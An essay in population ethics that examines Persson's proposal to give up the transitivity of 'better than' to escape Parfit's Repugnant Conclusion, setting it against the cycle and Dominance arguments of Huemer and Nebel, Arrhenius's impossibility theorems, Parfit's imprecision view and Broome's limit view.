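Muñoz suggests a more plausible rule for the spectrum. The series starts with 10¹¹ people at welfare level 100. Each later population is ten times as large and one level lower, so the hundredth has 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1. Every population has two fixed scores, its average welfare and its total welfare. If two populations have averages that are close, the one with the greater total is better. If their averages are far apart, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before, but the first is better than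 the last. Three populations are enough for a cycle, since the fiftieth is better than the first, the hundredth is better than the fiftieth, and the first is better than the hundredth.

Muñoz counts averages as far apart only when they differ by about 99, and calls this rule simplistic. With that cut-off, the ninety-ninth population, whose members are at level 2, is still better than the first. This result is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion. A cut-off of 50 would avoid this result and still produce cycles.

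Temkin might reply that this is just his Essentially Comparative View, because the importance of total welfare depends on which populations we compare. Muñoz agrees that the rule is comparative in a broad sense, but points out that the scores do not change. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, makes the same point with an invented relation, "more ertnog than". If two objects differ in height by at least two inches, the taller is more ertnog, and otherwise the heavier is. Objects 11, 12 and 13 inches tall, weighing 5, 4 and 3 pounds, form a cycle, although the relation depends only on their own heights and weights. Handfield adds that comparative value does not have to violate transitivity either, because how good an outcome is could depend on which options are available while the ranking within each set of options remained transitive.

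Persson's three pains have the same structure as Handfield's objects, with stimulation in place of height and duration in place of weight. When two stimulations differ by less than two units, the shorter pain is better, and when they differ by more, the weaker one can be better. So the ranking he describes is not contradictory, even if Temkin is right that Y cannot have exactly the same value as both X and Z. But a rule for ranking pains also needs a justification. Persson ignores small differences in stimulation because he thinks they make no difference at all to how much the pains hurt, and Temkin disputes this.

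## Rival ways out and the cost of giving up transitivity

Stuart Rachels's *Repugnance or Intransitivity* (2004), subtitled "A Repugnant But Forced Choice", is the chapter before Persson's in the 2004 volume. On this view, we must either accept the Repugnant Conclusion or deny that "better than" is transitive. Rachels had already denied transitivity in *A Set of Solutions to Parfit's Problems* (2001). His theory there includes a "Conflation Principle", on which one outcome is hedonically better than another if it would be better for someone to have all the experiences in the first than all those in the second. Comparing populations then amounts to comparing very long lives.

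We have to choose between accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and giving up transitivity only if the arguments for the conclusion have no other weak point. Parfit rejects some of their premises, and Broome thinks one of the arguments is invalid. Their replies matter to Persson because his own solution, giving up transitivity, is hard to accept.

### The cost of cycles

To block the Repugnant Conclusion, Persson only has to deny that the last population in the spectrum is better than the first. But most people who reject the conclusion also think the first is better than the last. The comparisons then form a cycle, in which every population is worse than some other. Persson's longer example of three pains also forms a cycle.

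In one of his two arguments against cycles, Huemer supposes that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, she will pay a little to exchange it for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and more again to exchange B for A. She then has A again but less money. Huemer notes that some opponents of transitivity, including Rachels, question whether it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but he finds that their only grounds for this are their rejection of transitivity.

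The other argument needs no assumption about rational choice. It uses Dominance, the principle that if A is better than B, and C is better than D, then A and C together are better than B and D together, provided that how they are related doesn't affect their value. We can apply this principle to Rachels's spectrum of 26 pains, which Nebel (2018) reproduces in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. Pain 1 is a year of excruciating agony. Each later pain lasts twice as long as the one before and is slightly less intense, until pain 26 is about 34 million years of mild discomfort. Many people judge each pain worse than the one before, but pain 1 worse than pain 26.

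We can compare all the odd-numbered pains with all the even-numbered ones. If we replace 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 25 with 26, all thirteen changes are for the worse, so the even-numbered pains are worse. But we could instead replace 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on up to 24 with 25, and 26 with 1. Those thirteen changes are also for the worse, so the odd-numbered pains are worse. The two collections cannot each be worse than the other.

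If we made the changes one at a time and linked the results, we would be assuming transitivity. Dominance avoids this by comparing combinations directly, first of two pairs, then of those two and a third, and so on. Persson would therefore have to reject Dominance as well. He has some reason to, since he already denies that a large difference in value must be the sum of the smaller ones. But the pains could belong to people on distant planets who never affect each other, and it is hard to see how a combination could not be worse when every part of it is worse.

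Nebel's own argument uses lives that contain both pleasure and pain. The first has a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step the pain lasts twice as long and becomes slightly milder, while the pleasure lasts half as long and becomes slightly more intense. The last life has about 34 million years of very mild pain and three years of ecstasy. Anyone who trusts the steps in Rachels's spectrum should agree that each of these lives is worse than the one before, but if they also trust the comparison between the spectrum's two ends, they should judge the first life bad and the last one good.

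Nebel adds the Badness Principle, that whatever is worse than something bad is also bad. If the first life is bad, so is the second, and so on to the last, which was supposed to be good. Someone who accepts all the comparisons must hold that something good can be worse than something not good, or else that nothing is good or bad at all. Nebel supports the principle by comparing "bad" with words like "tall", since anyone taller than a tall person is also tall by the same standard.

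Persson could reply that the Badness Principle is a case of transitivity if "bad" means "worse than a neutral outcome", such as a universe without sentient beings. The principle then takes us from "the neutral outcome is better than X" and "X is better than Y" to "the neutral outcome is better than Y", so someone who rejects transitivity need not accept it. But this reply makes giving up transitivity more damaging. Even with cycles, we might have hoped to sort outcomes into good and bad and avoid the bad ones. Without the principle, we could not conclude that an outcome is bad from the fact that it is worse than something terrible.

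There is also an argument from language. As Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) point out, it sounds like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. Temkin grants that "better than" has a transitive sense, but thinks it also refers to an important normative relation that need not be transitive. This may answer the linguistic argument, but not Huemer's, which applies to any relation that obeys Dominance and cannot hold in both directions.

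### The paradox without transitivity

Even if we accept these costs, giving up transitivity does not remove every conflict between our beliefs about populations. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, proves an impossibility theorem with four conditions:

- **Quality:** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is better than any population with very low positive welfare.
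- **Non-Anti Egalitarianism:** A perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- **Dominance Addition:** If we raise everyone's welfare and add any number of people with positive welfare, the result is better.
- **Maximality:** In any set of populations, at least one is not worse than any other.

The theorem is that no "weak population axiology" satisfies all four. A weak population axiology ranks the populations in any finite set by the relation "at least as good as", which need not be transitive. It can even rank the same two populations differently in different sets.

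Huemer's three populations illustrate the proof: A (a million people at 100), A+ (the same people at 101, with 99 million others at 1) and Z (all 100 million at 3). Dominance Addition implies that A+ is better than A, and Non-Anti Egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. If A is the kind of population Quality describes, A is better than Z. Each of the three is then worse than one of the others, which violates Maximality.

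Maximality is logically close to a ban on cycles, so the theorem will not persuade someone who already accepts cycles. But it shows that if they keep the other three conditions, they must accept that in some set of populations, whichever one we pick, we could have picked a better one.

One could reject transitivity without accepting cycles. As Nebel notes, the two ends of a chain might be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This view also avoids the money pump. But Persson would then have to give up the belief that A is better than Z, and with it Quality. Z would also be the only one of the three populations that is not worse than another, so someone choosing among them who wanted to avoid any outcome when a better one was available would have to choose Z.

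Cycles cause a different problem for choice. According to act-consequentialism, an action is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. In a cycle, each outcome is worse than some other, so every action is wrong. Arrhenius considers treating this as a genuine moral dilemma, but thinks that it should always be possible to avoid acting wrongly. Saying instead that none of the actions is right or wrong would imply that it isn't wrong to choose a further option that gives everyone a terrible life, though that choice is clearly wrong.

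Principles about what to choose face a similar problem even if they don't rank outcomes, as Arrhenius shows in a second theorem. Suppose we add a fourth population to Huemer's three, with 100 million people at 4. Choosing Z is wrong, since the same number of people would all be better off in the fourth population. If choosing Z is wrong, so is choosing A+, which is less equal than Z and has a lower average. If choosing A+ is wrong, so is choosing A, whose people would all be better off in A+. And if it is wrong to choose the excellent lives in A, it is also wrong to choose the very modest ones in the fourth population, so every option is wrong.

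The step from A+ to A is the weakest. Arrhenius concedes that there are counterexamples to the principle behind it. Suppose a woman would be better off with a child, and could have one with a mild handicap or, by acting differently, have the same child without it. The second possibility makes it wrong to have the child with the handicap, but doesn't make it wrong to have no child. However, Arrhenius reports that the impossibility remains when weaker conditions replace this principle. Persson's way out may let us keep all our comparisons of value, but we would still need a way to choose among the outcomes.

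### Imprecision in place of nontransitivity

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks that denying transitivity very probably leads to scepticism about practical reason, and suggests instead that some options in a spectrum are incommensurable. Parfit (2016) takes a similar approach.

Parfit holds that every life worth living makes the world better, and that the value of such lives does not diminish as their number grows. He also holds that enough lives of high quality are better than *any* number of lives of much lower quality, which makes the higher lives "lexically" better. The usual objection is that the spectrum must then contain two neighbouring qualities of life that are almost the same, though one is lexically better than the other.

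Parfit answers that comparisons between qualitatively different things are often imprecise, as with the novelist and the two poets, so "not better than" is not transitive. Each population in the spectrum may fail to be better than its larger neighbour, although the first is better than the last. On his view, "better than" remains transitive, but the premise that a larger, slightly worse-off population is better is false.

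Parfit and Persson both deny that goodness is a position on a numerical scale. Parfit locates the imprecision in the comparison of values, so neighbouring populations are only roughly comparable and the steps of the spectrum fail. Persson instead locates it in how a supervenient property depends on its base, so the steps can be definite improvements, but the inference from them fails.

To keep transitivity, Parfit has to reject a step in the argument that combines mere addition with the spectrum. In that step everyone moves to 99, so the people at 101 lose 2 units each and a million times as many people at 95 gain 4 each. The gains are two million times the losses, but Parfit has to say that the change would not be an improvement, because the best lives would be slightly less good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but finds it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

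Nebel's mixed lives raise a difficulty here as well. If one life is bad and the next is not, the next is surely better. So if each life is only worse than or roughly comparable to the one before, and the first is bad, they must all be bad. Rough comparability therefore does not stop the argument from concluding that a good life is bad.

Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Parfit's view leads to a conclusion almost as bad as the one it avoids. Imprecision arises when lives differ in quality, so Fanciullo starts with lives that are just as good as those in A but last only a minute. Ten billion lives of 80 years contain about 4 × 10¹⁷ minutes. A population with more one-minute lives than that contains more life of the same quality, so it should be better than A. Suppose each of these lives then gains a hundred drab but worthwhile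 years, with the minute of ecstasy scattered among them. This takes nothing away, so the result should be better still. By transitivity, it is better than A, even though each life in it contains only one minute of ecstasy in a hundred drab years.

The first step is open to doubt. Fanciullo imagines each short life as a slice of a life in A, with its memories. That may preserve the quality of someone's experiences, but Parfit counts deep friendship and bringing up children well among the best things in life, and remembering a friendship is not the same as having one. If these goods need time, a minute-long life cannot have the quality of a life in A. Fanciullo's objection is stronger if all that matters is how life feels.

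### Small losses that stop above a limit

Broome agrees with Parfit that "better than" is transitive, but denies that imprecision is needed to stop the spectrum argument. He calls it a "Continuum Fallacy" to overlook that a value may keep falling by ever smaller amounts and still stay well above zero.

Broome makes the point with a graph, but a simple formula also illustrates it. Suppose that the value of *n* billion people at welfare level *w* is *w* × *n*/(*n* + 10). Ten billion people at 100 then score 50. The welfare that a larger population needs in order to be better is:

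| Population | Welfare needed |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | more than 75 |
| 40 billion | more than 62.5 |
| 80 billion | more than 56.25 |
| 1 trillion | more than 50.5 |

The figures keep falling but never reach 50. For every population with positive welfare, there is a better one that is larger and slightly worse off, as Parfit's premise requires. Yet no population at 50 or below, however large, is better than the original 10 billion people. The ranking is complete, precise and transitive, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

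This ranking violates the stronger premise that more people can always make up for a *fixed* loss, such as a tenth of everyone's welfare. Once there are 90 billion people, no increase in numbers makes up for such a loss. Broome thinks the fixed-loss premise seems attractive only because we confuse two claims, which we can't reliably tell apart by intuition. One is that for every population, some loss is small enough for more people to make up for. The other is that the same loss is small enough for every population. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, reconsiders Rachels's and Temkin's counterexamples with this distinction in mind.

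Broome also argues that imprecision does not help to block the argument. If a larger population is only roughly comparable to its neighbour, adding still more people might make it the better of the two, and the spectrum could continue. It could not continue only if no number of people would be enough. But then there is already a limit like the one at 50, and that limit blocks the argument without imprecision.

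This is a good reply to the spectrum argument as Parfit states it, but it doesn't affect Huemer's version of mere addition, which reaches very low welfare in two steps. It also doesn't answer the combined argument, in which welfare falls by one unit at each step and each fall has separate support. Anyone who accepts that support at every level accepts a fixed loss at each step, so a defender of the limit must, like Parfit, reject one of the argument's premises at some level.

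### Limiting the value of numbers

The formula used above also caps the value of numbers, because people at level *w* never score more than *w*, however many there are. Parfit considers views on which the value of extra lives diminishes towards a limit, and objects that they become indefensible when applied to suffering. Someone's suffering shouldn't matter less because many others are suffering too. Yet under the formula, ten billion people at −100 score −50, and another ten billion would lower this to about −67, whereas if a trillion people were already at −100, ten billion more would lower the score by only 0.01.

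Broome replies that a limit on the exchange between numbers and welfare does not entail diminishing value, because we could represent the same ranking on a scale where each extra person counts equally. That is true, but a new scale doesn't change the ranking. With a trillion people at −100, the formula ranks lowering each of them by 0.02 as worse than adding ten billion more at −100. Most people would find that hard to accept, whichever scale we use.

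Persson blocks the spectrum without such a cap, so he can hold that each additional life is worth as much as the one before.

### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to accept every premise and the Repugnant Conclusion with them. Huemer holds that we have reason to distrust the intuition against it. He suggests that when we compare A and Z, we may be asking which we would rather live in, which ignores how many other people get to live in Z. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, since beyond a certain size they all seem much the same. Parfit answers that we don't need to imagine large numbers to understand the belief that *no* number of barely worthwhile lives would be enough.

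Torbjörn Tännsjö, who co-edited the 2004 volume, defended the conclusion in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) and returned to the subject in 2020. He has suggested that even fairly privileged people have lives not far above zero. If so, the lives in Z may be much like ours, and the conclusion seems less repugnant.

Tim Mulgan's *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002) creates a problem for this defence. On the total principle, 10 billion people at −100 have a total of −1 trillion, so 2 trillion people at −1 would be worse. If lives just above zero are much like ours, lives just below it can't be very different. Enough fairly ordinary lives would then be worse than billions of lives of terrible suffering. Parfit adds that the spectrum could extend to the earliest sentient animals, so enough lizards enjoying the sun would be better than many people living the best human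 lives.

One can also deny that the Repugnant Conclusion is decisive against a theory without accepting the conclusion. In a joint statement in *Utilitas*, 29 authors held that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it does not avoid the conclusion. If they are right, avoiding it is not a strong enough reason to give up transitivity. Persson's argument from supervenience would be unaffected, because it does not use the Repugnant Conclusion as a premise.
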